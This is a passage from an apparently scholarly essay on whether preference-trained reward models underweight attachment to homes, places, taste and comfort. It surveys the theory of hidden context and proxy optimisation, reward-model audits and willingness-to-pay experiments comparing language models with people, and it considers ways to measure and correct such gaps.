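*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is not in the reward model's input. In the café example, the hidden context is whether a resident is attached to the café. The paper's own example is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps most of them slightly but could leave a few unable to afford college.

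Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of options compared equally often, standard preference training ranks options by their *Borda count*. This is the average probability that people choose an option over the alternatives, and it is equivalent to a well-known voting rule. Each person's contribution to an option's score depends only on how high she ranks it among all the options she might face. Once a resident ranks the café first, loving it more doesn't raise its score.

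The paper also proves that pooling gives the same ranking as average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every option. (The variation also has to be reasonably well behaved, as a bell curve is.) The café doesn't meet this condition because keeping it has enormous value for a few people and slightly negative value for everyone else.

Better training on the same choices can't solve the problem in general. Two towns could differ only in how much the attached tenth of residents value their café, 13 units in one and 3 in the other. If everyone always chooses what they prefer, one choice in ten is for keeping the café in both towns, even though keeping it gives higher average utility in the first town and replacing it does in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such choices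 alone, even with unlimited data.

They also found an effect of hidden context in real preference data. Some raters of HH-RLHF had judged which answer was more helpful, and others which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each kind of judgement and one on both together, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and the pooled model did so 25.1% of the time. Pooling can therefore change which answers a reward model scores higher. However, the hidden context here was the instruction that raters had followed, not their attachment to anything.

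### Whether the café deserves to win

The claim that the town should keep the café assumes that we can compare utilities across people, so that 13 units for one resident outweigh 1 unit for each of nine others. The choices can't establish that, because in the Bradley–Terry model a person's units reflect how consistently she chooses. A difference of 13 means that she would pick the replacement about twice in a million choices, but someone else might choose just as consistently and mind the loss much less.

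Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility gives intense preferences full weight, so the same rule that can save a café a few people adore can also close a shop because a few people detest the owner.

With more cafés, we can show the harm without comparing one person's losses with another's gains. Suppose the town has ten cafés, each loved by a different tenth of the residents, and the council replaces all ten because it follows the pooled score every time. Each resident gains 1 unit nine times and loses 13 units once, so each ends up 4 units worse off by her own reckoning. No real town is this tidy, and some people aren't attached to any café, but the example shows that pooling can harm a whole population even if no one is always in the minority.

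The most important objection is that this problem isn't specific to embodied or place-bound goods. The Pell Grant involves neither, and pooling would affect any intense minority preference in the same way. Pooling also poses little threat to embodied goods that nearly everyone likes, such as a warm bedroom or the taste of salt. Place-bound goods are unusually vulnerable because most people have no attachment to any given place, and attachment depends heavily on the person, as it did for the Colorado students. A family's soup may be vulnerable for the same reason.

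The example also simplifies how developers collect preference data. The residents chose for themselves, whereas a rater who reads the woman's question may try to judge what would be best for her. Pooling then combines guesses about her attachment, which could be a better or worse guide to what is best for her than the raters' own preferences. Anything she mentions in the prompt is no longer hidden context, so the loss from pooling is greatest for people who don't think to mention what they are attached to.

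### What happens when training pushes on the score

A faulty score does most of its damage once a system starts trying to raise it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a machine that maximises a score covering only some of the things a person cares about. More of each thing is always better for her, but the things compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, everything the score omits will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could still raise the score by giving up a little of an omitted good and using the freed resources for something the score includes.

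Suppose an automated planner is redesigning the woman's house. Convenience and familiarity are each worth one unit of utility per point, and the planner can reach any combination that satisfies

convenience² + familiarity² ≤ 100

The house starts with 2 points of convenience and 9 of familiarity, worth 11 to her in total. The planner's score counts only convenience, so the planner fits a stairlift and a better shower. The house now has 7 points of each, worth 14, and she would be better off if the planner stopped there. But it continues until the house has 10 points of convenience and none of familiarity. The house is then worth 10 to her, less than the 11 it was worth at the start.

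Reducing an omitted good to its minimum doesn't always leave her worse off, but it matters a great deal how low that minimum is. If familiarity couldn't fall below 4, perhaps because she refused to let anyone touch the kitchen, the planner would finish at about 9.2 and 4. The total, about 13.2, is better than where she started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the outcome can become arbitrarily bad. An omitted good must have a low enough minimum, and the machine must push its score as high as possible. For any given level of utility, the achievable states at least that good must also form a bounded set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. This last condition holds, for example, when utility and resource costs both add up across goods, every good costs at least some minimum amount per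 unit, and further gains in any good become worth less and less relative to their cost.

The mathematics is sound, but preference training meets its conditions only loosely. A reward model scores whole answers and may give the kitchen a small weight instead of none. In the planner's case, giving familiarity a quarter of its true weight would produce a design with about 9.7 points of convenience and 2.4 of familiarity. That design is worth 12.1 to the woman, more than the original house but well below the best design, at 14.1. Underweighting familiarity therefore still harms her, though much less than leaving it out.

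An assistant may also be able to mention both the shower and the kitchen, and then the two hardly compete. They compete more when the answer has to be short or recommend one home. The theorem also assumes that the score never changes, but developers can revise a reward model when they notice a problem.

Training also stops well before the highest possible score, partly because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That penalty protects the starting model's habits, good or bad. For example, it helps preserve a habit of asking people what they would miss about their homes, but makes that habit slightly harder to learn if the starting model lacks it.

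## What do tests of existing reward models show?

Researchers can look for such losses directly by comparing the scores a reward model gives to different answers. They have done this for values such as freedom, religious belief and national pride, mostly with open models much smaller than the leading assistants. No published study seems to have tested whether reward models give the taste of a dish or attachment to a home the same weight as people do. (The "embodied reward models" in robotics papers such as *Position* (2026) score robots on tasks such as picking things up and putting them down.) The closest evidence is a comparison of how ten reward models and about 12,500 people rank things like breathing, gravity and computers.

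### Every possible one-word answer

A reward model can score any answer to a question. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Sorting the scores gives each model's complete ranking of one-token answers. This method, called exhaustive token search, lets researchers find unexpected high-scoring answers without guessing beforehand which ones to test.

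The ten models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Their rankings differed a lot. One small Gemma-based model put "love" first, with "wonder" and "hope" close behind. It also scored "sonder" very highly, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity", "discovery" and "loyalty" highly.

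Most of the models also scored common words higher than rare ones, partly because pleasant words tend to be common. After adjustment for how positive each word is, the bias remained in five of the ten models for "greatest thing" but in only two for "best thing". Such a bias would tend to raise the score of a common word like "home" relative to a rarer one, such as the name of a regional soup.

We can't learn much about place-bound goods from the search, because it scores single tokens, which can name a kind of thing, such as "kitchen", but hardly ever a particular one, such as the 82-year-old woman's kitchen. The question is also about what is greatest, which is different from what someone would refuse to give up. The woman might well answer "love" and still not want to leave her house.

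### Where reward models and people disagree

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things from Wikipedia, with pictures, and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected about 1.8 million choices on about 7,500 items and turned them into a ranking with the Elo system from chess. The researchers gave the reward models the prompt "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had them score the same items.

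The models' rankings agreed moderately with the human ranking, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.29. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a model's ranking therefore matched the human one on about 64.5% of pairs on average, while two models' rankings matched each other on about 77.5%.

The paper names several kinds of thing that the models ranked lower than people did:

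| Item | People's rank | Models' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 202.55 | 6,591 |

The researchers describe the first three rows as concepts related to nature and life. Most of the models' top-ranked items were emotional, such as unconditional love, imagination, hope and happiness, although one model's top item was "Sports bra". Christian and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect "blindspots in learning value through language or literary reference alone", without the experience of having a body.

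That is the worry about embodied goods, but the table supports it only weakly. Items that people rank near the top have little room to rise, so when two rankings agree as loosely as these do, those items will usually come lower in the other list, whether or not they have anything to do with the body. Breathing, at 321, was still in the models' top 5%. Finding a bias against embodied goods would require comparing them with other items that people rank equally high. The paper doesn't make that comparison, and its examples don't suggest what the result would be. Electronics, which people value mostly for reasons other than bodily experience, fell much further than breathing did.

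Sex is clearly an embodied good, and the models ranked it far lower than visitors to the website did. But developers train reward models to penalise harmful answers, and the models may have learned to give low scores to the whole subject. The researchers offer the same explanation for the low rank of "Black people", since terms for identity groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. The tasks also differed, because visitors saw a photograph and could go by their own taste, while the models scored replies to a question to which "Breathing" is a rather odd answer. The visitors may also not be typical of people in general, since they chose to spend their free time ranking Wikipedia articles.

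Food appears in an appendix, where Christian and colleagues examined which words Gemma language models gave the highest probability as answers. Asked for the best thing ever in one word, the largest Gemma 2 base model ranked "Chocolate" fourth and "Pizza" sixth, with "Cake" also in the top twenty. The list from the assistant version of the same model began with love, happiness and joy. The foods were missing from that list and from the reward models' top answers.

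Embodied goods seem to disappear somewhere between pretraining and the reward model, but the loss may be harmless. People often answer "pizza" to such a question as a joke, and a rater's choice of "love" instead doesn't show how much she enjoys pizza. At least one assistant evidently still represented chocolate as something good, though it seldom gave it as an answer. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, "chocolate" was among the words whose probability fell most when the question changed from the best thing to the worst. "Home" ranked higher than the foods, coming tenth for the smallest Gemma 2 assistant.

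### What a reward model inherits from its base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the ten reward models again on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the greatest thing and half for the worst. They compared scores for two sets of words compiled by psychologists. *Agency* words concern achieving one's own goals, such as "success" and "skills", and *communion* words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

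For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect what each model treats as good. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

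Another test used a dictionary of moral words. For positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. The result for loyalty and sanctity is harder to interpret, because Gemma-based models also ranked those words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever". A model that treated loyalty as especially good should have ranked it lower there. Gemma-based models may give loyalty words higher scores whatever the question.

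To find where the difference came from, the researchers looked at the language models underneath. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word as the answer and q is the probability that Llama gives it, they scored the word as

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives "freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 60%, the score is the average probability, 0.35, times log 6, or about 0.63. A code fragment with probabilities of one and six in a million has the same ratio but scores almost zero, so words that neither model is likely to produce barely count. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants, "freedom" scored above "love" every time, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The same split between agency and communion appeared before any tuning, in the two pretrained models that the researchers checked.

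They then trained new reward models on Llama and Gemma with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap was smaller when there was more data, and the two were roughly similar after about 100,000 comparisons. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though that team had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

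These results compare reward models with one another and not with any human ranking, so they can't show whether the Llama-based or the Gemma-based models are closer to what people value, or whether either is close. Even if enough data made the gap vanish, both models could still be wrong in the same way. In the training run with 77,000 comparisons, the Gemma-based model came to rank "neighbors" lower and the Llama-based one came to rank "families" higher. These changes brought the two models closer together, but nobody knows what the right rankings would be.

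The experiments are indirectly relevant to the woman's house because they show that a difference from pretraining can survive training on tens of thousands of preference comparisons. If pretraining text underplays the everyday ease of a familiar kitchen, preference data that rarely mention kitchens might not correct this. But reward models inherit only some differences from their base models, as the pizza and chocolate results show, and nobody has measured how the base models treat this subject before preference training.

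### Secular answers and low national pride

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested whole replies instead of single words. They took questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in over a hundred countries about topics such as religion, family and politics, and matched each question to a real user's prompt. GPT-4o then wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite answers to the survey question, and rewrote each reply in 16 styles. Four of the six models tested were ordinary language models prompted to act as judges, and only two, both developed by Skywork, were trained reward models.

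Given no information about the user, all six models tended to choose replies that treated God as unimportant, expressed little national pride and didn't favour more respect for authority. They also put self-expression and quality of life above economic and physical security. On the survey's two main dimensions, 29% of the roughly 94,000 respondents share this combination of secular and self-expressive values, while about 54% fall on the traditional side. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that assistants' answers favour secular values more than people's do.

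The finding on national pride is narrow because it rests on one survey question and apparently one prompt. A judge might also reject a proud reply because an AI assistant has no country to be proud of, which would be little evidence of how the judge treats a user's pride in her own country.

The best model picked the reply that suited the user 42% of the time with no description of the user, and about 75% of the time with a full description, which contained around 200 statements about values and four about style. When the description contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. That figure is high largely because the test included only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under the same condition. Still, the gap between 75% and 99% suggests that models lose track of a relevant detail among many irrelevant ones. They could miss the woman's pear tree in the same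 way, since she might mention it only once in a long conversation about heating, stairs and solicitors' fees.

When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched her preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. One of the two trained reward models had the largest gap, at 47 points. So if the woman likes a warm tone, a warm reply that ignores the house could beat a brisk one that takes it seriously.

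An earlier set of reward models seems to lean away from secular, self-expressive values. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven of them score the possible answers to American opinion-poll questions, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with how different groups had answered. The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, who seem less likely to hold those values.

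The two studies used different models and questions, but the method may also explain part of the conflict. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Elle's softmax conversion turns these into 40%, 33% and 27%. If one group of people splits 45–30–25 and another splits 80–15–5, both rank the answers in the same order as the model, but the model's percentages are much closer to the first group's. A reward model whose scores lie close together will therefore resemble whichever group is most divided, even if it ranks the answers as a less divided group does. Some of the groups with the worst matches had strong ideologies or particular religions, which would fit this explanation, though Elle didn't test it.

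Telling these older models whom to represent had little effect. Elle added short descriptions, such as the person's sex or region, which produced effects of only 0.06 to 0.15. The models often matched the group better without the description. Ghate and colleagues had told their models what the user valued, which is more informative than a demographic label. If that explains the difference, telling a model that the user is 82 and widowed would help her less than adding a sentence about the tree. The newer models may also be better at using context.

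### What else affects the score

A reward model can also neglect a good because something unrelated has more influence on its scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much features of a conversation raised or lowered the scores of a small open reward model. It separated helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model's developers wanted it to reward, from 17 features the model might have picked up by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. It then compared the model with an earlier version that hadn't trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset.

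Other things being equal, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before that training and 2.09 points higher after it. Eloquence added 1.40 points before and 0.81 after, so the training reduced this unintended influence but didn't remove it. The model also learned to penalise sexually explicit content, which makes the harmlessness explanation for the low ranking of sex more plausible.

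In 26% of the answer pairs it had trained on, the model still gave the higher score to the answer that the human rater had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the model had agreed with the rater before training but disagreed afterward. Rater error probably explains some of this disagreement. Where the model disagreed with the rater both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the rater only 34% of the time. But if few raters care about a particular good, their preference for it would look much like noise in such a dataset, and a model that learns to ignore noise could ignore that good too.

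Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated what a reward model learns in general from what it learns by heart. Their measure for each pair of answers was

memorisation = P(correct if trained on the pair) − P(correct if not)

Researchers trained a reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, so that each pair of responses was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on a pair and 0.4 when not, its memorisation of that pair is 0.5.

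One of their two datasets, PRISM, records how strongly each user preferred the chosen answer, and the researchers used that strength in training. The model became better at predicting strong preferences for pairs it had seen in training. For pairs it hadn't seen, strong preferences were hardly easier to predict than mild ones, except at the extremes. In the example of the café that one resident in ten loves, the learned score lost the strength of those residents' attachment. Recording that strength may not help much if the model learns it only for the conversations in the dataset.

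On unseen pairs, the model relied on simple rules, such as preferring the longer answer and the one that complies with the request. It got exceptions right mostly by memorising them. In PRISM, the exceptions were often cases where the user had chosen a very short answer, sometimes a single word.

Suppose a rater prefers the reply "What would you miss most about the house?" to draft A, which discusses the stairs and the heating. The reply is short and doesn't give the advice the woman asked for. A reward model could memorise that choice and still give low scores to similar questions in other conversations. This extrapolates from Verhoeven and colleagues' results, which concern short answers in general. A test that found a higher score for draft B would also have to rule out length as the cause before attributing the score to the pear tree.

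The values audit by Obi and colleagues had no category for taste or place because of how they built their list of values. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and grouped the papers they found by theme. This method will include justice and duty, which philosophers discuss as human values, but is unlikely to include foods such as soup.

The audit also covered both the answers that raters chose and those they rejected, so its percentages describe what the conversations contain, not which values the raters favoured. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to two more datasets, where information seeking and wisdom or knowledge again dominated. This makes it more likely that such datasets consist largely of requests for information, but it doesn't show that raters care little about comfort or home.

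### Loyalty, tradition and pride as substitutes for a direct test

We have no direct test of whether reward models undervalue homes, and low national pride or a secular lean is only weak evidence that they do. A nation is a place by Tuan's definition, and a proud citizen may feel about her country some of what the woman feels about her street. But the woman could be ashamed of her country and still know every drawer in her kitchen. Similarly, a reward model could favour neutral replies about nations and still give full weight to what a user says about her own house.

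The World Values Survey measures tradition mostly through questions about God, authority, abortion and what children should learn. This is a poor guide to how attached people are to their homes, since many atheists also find it very hard to leave theirs. Traditional values might even lead the woman to choose the flat, if she believes that a mother should live near her daughter and let the family look after her.

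Loyalty is similarly ambiguous. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) draws on anthropology to argue that values get their concrete meaning from the situations in which they guide people. The woman could stay because she is loyal to her husband's memory or move because she is loyal to her daughter, so we can't infer from a reward model's score for the word "loyalty" which choice it would favour.

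Communion is a better substitute, at least for the social side of these goods. In the experiments on comfort food and nostalgia, people valued a dish or a memory largely because it made them feel close to others. Reward models rank words like "love" and "connection" near the top. Someone who relied on national pride would therefore conclude that the models undervalue homes, but might conclude the opposite if they used communion instead.

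There isn't even a loose substitute for a test of taste. We can't infer from findings about religion or national pride whether a reward model would trade a good stew for a cheaper salad. The menu experiment involved food, but it tested language models designing menus, and its result had several possible explanations.

Even if people's national pride were correlated with their attachment to their own homes, low pride would only weakly predict low attachment. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, people one standard deviation below the mean in pride would average only 0.3 standard deviations below the mean in attachment. In people, the two feelings may have common roots in upbringing, but nobody has shown that a reward model's scores for them are correlated at all. Half of the ten models in the first study ranked "Unconditional love" above everything else on the list, and any of them might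 still score draft B no higher than draft A.

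## How could underweighting be measured and corrected?

Scores for loyalty or national pride don't measure what a model would trade for a home. To measure that, researchers have to offer a choice between the home and something else people want, and money is the easiest thing to vary. Ratings of each option aren't enough. According to *Preference evaluation of ground beef by untrained subjects*, knowing that people like one burger "moderately" and another "slightly" doesn't show how much more they would pay for the first, whereas a price difference of 25 cents a pound does. Economists therefore run *choice experiments*, in which people choose repeatedly between options whose features and prices vary.

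### Separating weight from knowledge

Suppose a landlord raises the rents on one street, and the tenants could move to equally good flats two miles away. A tenant's utility from a flat is

U = βa·a − βc·cost

where a is 1 for a flat on the tenant's own street and 0 for one elsewhere, and cost is the monthly rent in dollars. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities in place of scores, the chance of staying is σ(βa − βc × extra rent). This is 50% when the extra rent equals βa/βc, so that ratio is the most a typical tenant would pay to stay.

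Suppose the tenants' choices give βa = 2 and βc = 0.01, so they would give up $200 a month to stay on their street. A language model that advises people in the same situation has βa = 4 and βc = 0.05, so its choices imply only $80.

| Extra rent for staying | Tenants who stay | Model's advice to stay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 82% | 82% |
| $80 | 77% | 50% |
| $120 | 69% | 12% |
| $200 | 50% | 0.2% |

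The model's βa is twice the tenants', but this doesn't mean that the model gives the street more weight. Multiplying both coefficients by five makes choices more consistent without changing the trade-off, and dividing one coefficient by the other removes this effect. A badly designed test could miss the problem, because at $50 (the first row) the model's choices match the tenants' exactly.

A ratio of $80 may mean that the model overweights money in general, rather than underweighting the street in particular. Researchers could check this with a good that has little to do with the body or with place, such as faster broadband. If tenants would pay $50 a month for it and the model's choices imply $20, the model undervalues both goods by 60%. If the model's choices also imply $50, the problem is specific to the street.

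The model may also lack information about what the street is worth to the tenants. Researchers can test this by prompting it to predict the tenants' choices as well as to advise them. If its predictions also imply $80, it lacks the information. If its predictions imply $200 and its advice implies $80, it has the information but gives the tenants' attachment less weight than they do. A third version of the prompt could leave out how long the tenants have lived there, to test whether the model responds with a question about it.

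To test a reward model, researchers could write one reply that recommends staying and another that recommends moving. They would then raise the rent in the prompt step by step until the model scored the two replies equally. The replies would have to match in length and warmth, since either can affect the score.

### Harbour views and waiting rooms

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) ran a trade-off test of this kind on three language models. Each model chose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, for 240 pairs of rooms that varied in price and six other features. The researchers compared the results with a 2015 study of what people would pay at a Hong Kong hotel. The table gives values in Hong Kong dollars per night, averaged over two runs with the rooms in opposite orders.

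| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 352 | 240 | 252 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 421 | 258 | 161 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,273 | 378 | 159 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,425 | 730 | 421 |

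All three models valued the view at less than half of what people did, and a refundable booking at more than three times as much, so they weren't simply reluctant to spend the user's money. A bias against embodied goods doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern either. It would fit the results for the view, which a guest has to be there to enjoy, and the refund policy, which text can describe completely. But the models also overvalued club access, which included breakfast and evening cocktails, and those are embodied goods too.

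Wording explains much of the pattern. The prompt described what the club offered but said only that the view was of the harbour or the city. Removing the description of the club cut its value by almost half in every model. Adding beautiful boats and sunsets to the description of the harbour almost doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models, raising those two above the human figure. Swapping the order of the rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365.

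Several smaller models gave no usable values because they tended to choose whichever room came first or seemed to prefer paying more. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't favour the first option, but a longer description could still affect the score. A fair test would therefore need many wordings, and people would have to see the same ones as the models.

Prices for physical discomfort are even less stable. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, had six models accept or refuse money in return for making a user wait, walk, go hungry or feel pain. The lowest payment that a model would usually accept for an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, the minimum was between €1 and €5 for four models and about €149 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral refused even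 €1,000. Llama's minimum for the hour's wait was €0.96 when the prompt was in English and more than €1,000 when it was in Chinese.

Cedro and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with people, so the models' prices can't show which of them underweight comfort. But if translating a question multiplies a model's answer by a thousand, the model has no stable weight to correct. These models are now old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. Of the three in the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest and the least sensitive to paraphrasing.

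### What people would accept to leave home

The human side of the test is difficult too. *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities* (Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw, 2020) reports a choice experiment about moving, which was part of a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Respondents gave the percentage chance that they would stay where they were or move to each of two other places. The options varied in features such as income, crime and closeness to family. Some offered an exact copy of the respondent's current home, and some were only 0.2 miles away.

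Leaving had an average cost equivalent to about $54,000, or roughly 100% of household income, on top of the direct expense of moving. The figure was $23,000 for people who called themselves "mobile" and $155,000 for those who called themselves "rooted". Even a move of 0.2 miles had an average cost of about $34,000. Some of this cost may not reflect attachment, since it includes the trouble of moving and any general preference for leaving things as they are. An exact copy of the current home made no clear difference to respondents as a whole, but it appealed to the rooted, so some of what they value in a home can evidently be copied.

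Nobody in the survey had to pay or move. According to *Psychology of Eating the Future*, a review of research on new foods, people systematically overstate what they would pay when a choice is hypothetical. Koşar and colleagues could partly check the survey answers because some respondents later moved. Those respondents had given answers that implied much lower moving costs than the others' answers did. This is good evidence that the experiment identified the more attached respondents, but not that the dollar amounts were accurate.

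It also isn't clear whose moving cost a model should match. The median was $31,000, well below the average. Nearly a quarter of people had costs above $100,000, and a fifth had none or would have been glad to go. The main estimates left out the 12% who gave a 100% chance of staying in every scenario. These respondents spent less time on the survey, so some may have been careless, but others may be people who wouldn't move for any offer. A model that matched the average would overstate most people's attachment and greatly understate that of the most attached.

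The answer also depends on whether researchers ask what people would pay to stay or what they would accept to leave. In Koşar and colleagues' formula, utility rises with the logarithm of income. If a woman would agree to move only if her income doubled, moving lowers her utility by log 2. Giving up half her income would lower it by the same amount, so half is the most she would pay to stay. Rooted people require compensation of about 230% of income to move, which corresponds to paying about 70% to stay. If a model estimated that they would pay 70%, comparing that figure with the 230% would wrongly suggest severe underweighting.

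People may also object to being asked what they would pay. Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Place attachment and preferences for land-based wind power*, studied residents of a Norwegian municipality where a developer had proposed a wind farm near a village. The researchers first asked some residents what they would pay to avoid it, but immediately withdrew this question because several people protested. The remaining version, which offered lower municipal taxes as compensation, treats the unchanged landscape as something the residents already have a right to.

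The 308 respondents also rated statements about the village, such as "I feel Setskog is part of me". Those with average attachment wanted about 312 kroner ($33) a year for each turbine, and those one standard deviation more attached wanted 472. Attachment measured by a questionnaire therefore predicts how much compensation people would want for changes to a place. But 55% of respondents rejected the wind farm on every card, and the largest offer was 4,000 kroner a year. We can't know from the experiment whether they would have accepted 10,000 or refused any amount.

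Cohen would object to choice experiments themselves. As *Influence of Loss Aversion and Income Effect on Consumer Food Choice* notes, they rest on the theory that people get utility from a product's attributes, not from the product itself. This is close to treating a house as a container for value. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by making "the home you already have" one of the attributes, as Koşar and colleagues did by including the option to stay.

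### Before and after the first bite

People can taste food during an experiment, and tasting it sometimes changes their trade-offs. In *Consumer Preferences for Low-Amylose Rice*, participants would at first pay an extra 5.9 yen for a new variety of rice and 19.9 yen for a label showing that the rice came from Niigata, a Japanese prefecture. After tasting, they would pay an extra 19.3 yen for the variety and 8.3 yen for the label. A value model that perfectly matched the first set of answers would put the premium for the new variety at less than a third of what people would pay after tasting it.

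Tasting a food doesn't always have much effect on what people will pay for it. In *Athletes’ Sensory Evaluation and Willingness to Pay for High-Protein Bread*, participants bid for bread in an experimental auction, and information about the bread raised their bids more than tasting it did. When participants received the information first, tasting made no significant further difference to their bids.

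Information can also lower demand. Caputo, Sogari and Van Loo (2022), in *Do plant-based and blend meat alternatives taste like meat?*, gave American consumers burgers made of beef, plants, or 70% beef and 30% mushroom. Those who tasted blind liked the mushroom blend better than the plant-based burgers, but demand for the blend was lower among those who learned the ingredients first. A blind tasting isolates flavour, but people usually know what they are eating and may care about it, so the informed consumers' answers are a better standard for a model that recommends meals.

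### Teaching models more about the senses

If a trade-off test found a shortfall, the remedy would depend on the cause. Where a model lacks sensory information, developers can train it on human ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words for 11 kinds of sensory and bodily experience, then tested it on 1,572 other words. For each pair of test words, they measured how much the two words' ratings differed, and correlated the model's differences with people's. The correlation was 0.192 before training and 0.724 after.

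The model's taste ratings improved much less. Their correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.36 to 0.56, the lowest final figure of the 11, while seven of the others passed 0.8. Wu and colleagues attribute this to people rating most words below 1 out of 5 for taste, which left the model few strong flavours to learn from. If they are right, the model might learn more from a list made up mostly of foods.

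Training in another format transferred poorly. A copy of the model trained on multiple-choice questions about the senses rated words no better than the original on five of the 11 dimensions, including smell. It was trained on about 800 questions, while the English version was trained on nearly 26,000 single ratings, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Training in another language transferred better, and a copy trained on about 14,000 Dutch ratings reached a structural similarity of 0.577 on English words.

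This remedy takes little work because the ratings already exist. But it addresses only missing information, and the leading models already rate sensory qualities well, so it would mainly help reward models built on small base models. Since training on questions did little to improve ratings, we shouldn't expect training on ratings to change advice about dinner or moving house.

Sensors could supply information that nobody has written down. In *SmellNet*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2026) used low-cost gas sensors to record 50 foods and other natural substances, such as cashews, cumin and peaches, and 43 mixtures of scented oils and extracts. Their model, trained with the help of laboratory data on the substances' chemistry, identified which of the 50 substances it was given from sensor readings 63.3% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

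The dataset contains no human judgements of the smells. A model trained on it might detect cloves in the 82-year-old woman's kitchen, but not whether she likes them or whom they remind her of. This again supplies only a small part of the missing information. The equipment costs money, and the loss of privacy may be a bigger problem. Feng and colleagues hope that machines will one day smell signs of stress and disease, which many people would not want an assistant to do in their kitchen.

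### Fitting the score to the people affected

The most direct way to correct underweighting is to train the value model on trade-offs made by the people affected. Reusens and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Brand and colleagues in which further training brought a language model's willingness to pay closer to consumers'. This approach requires a new choice experiment for each kind of good, with all the difficulties of setting the standard. The correction might also not carry over from short choices between priced options to long answers about someone's life.

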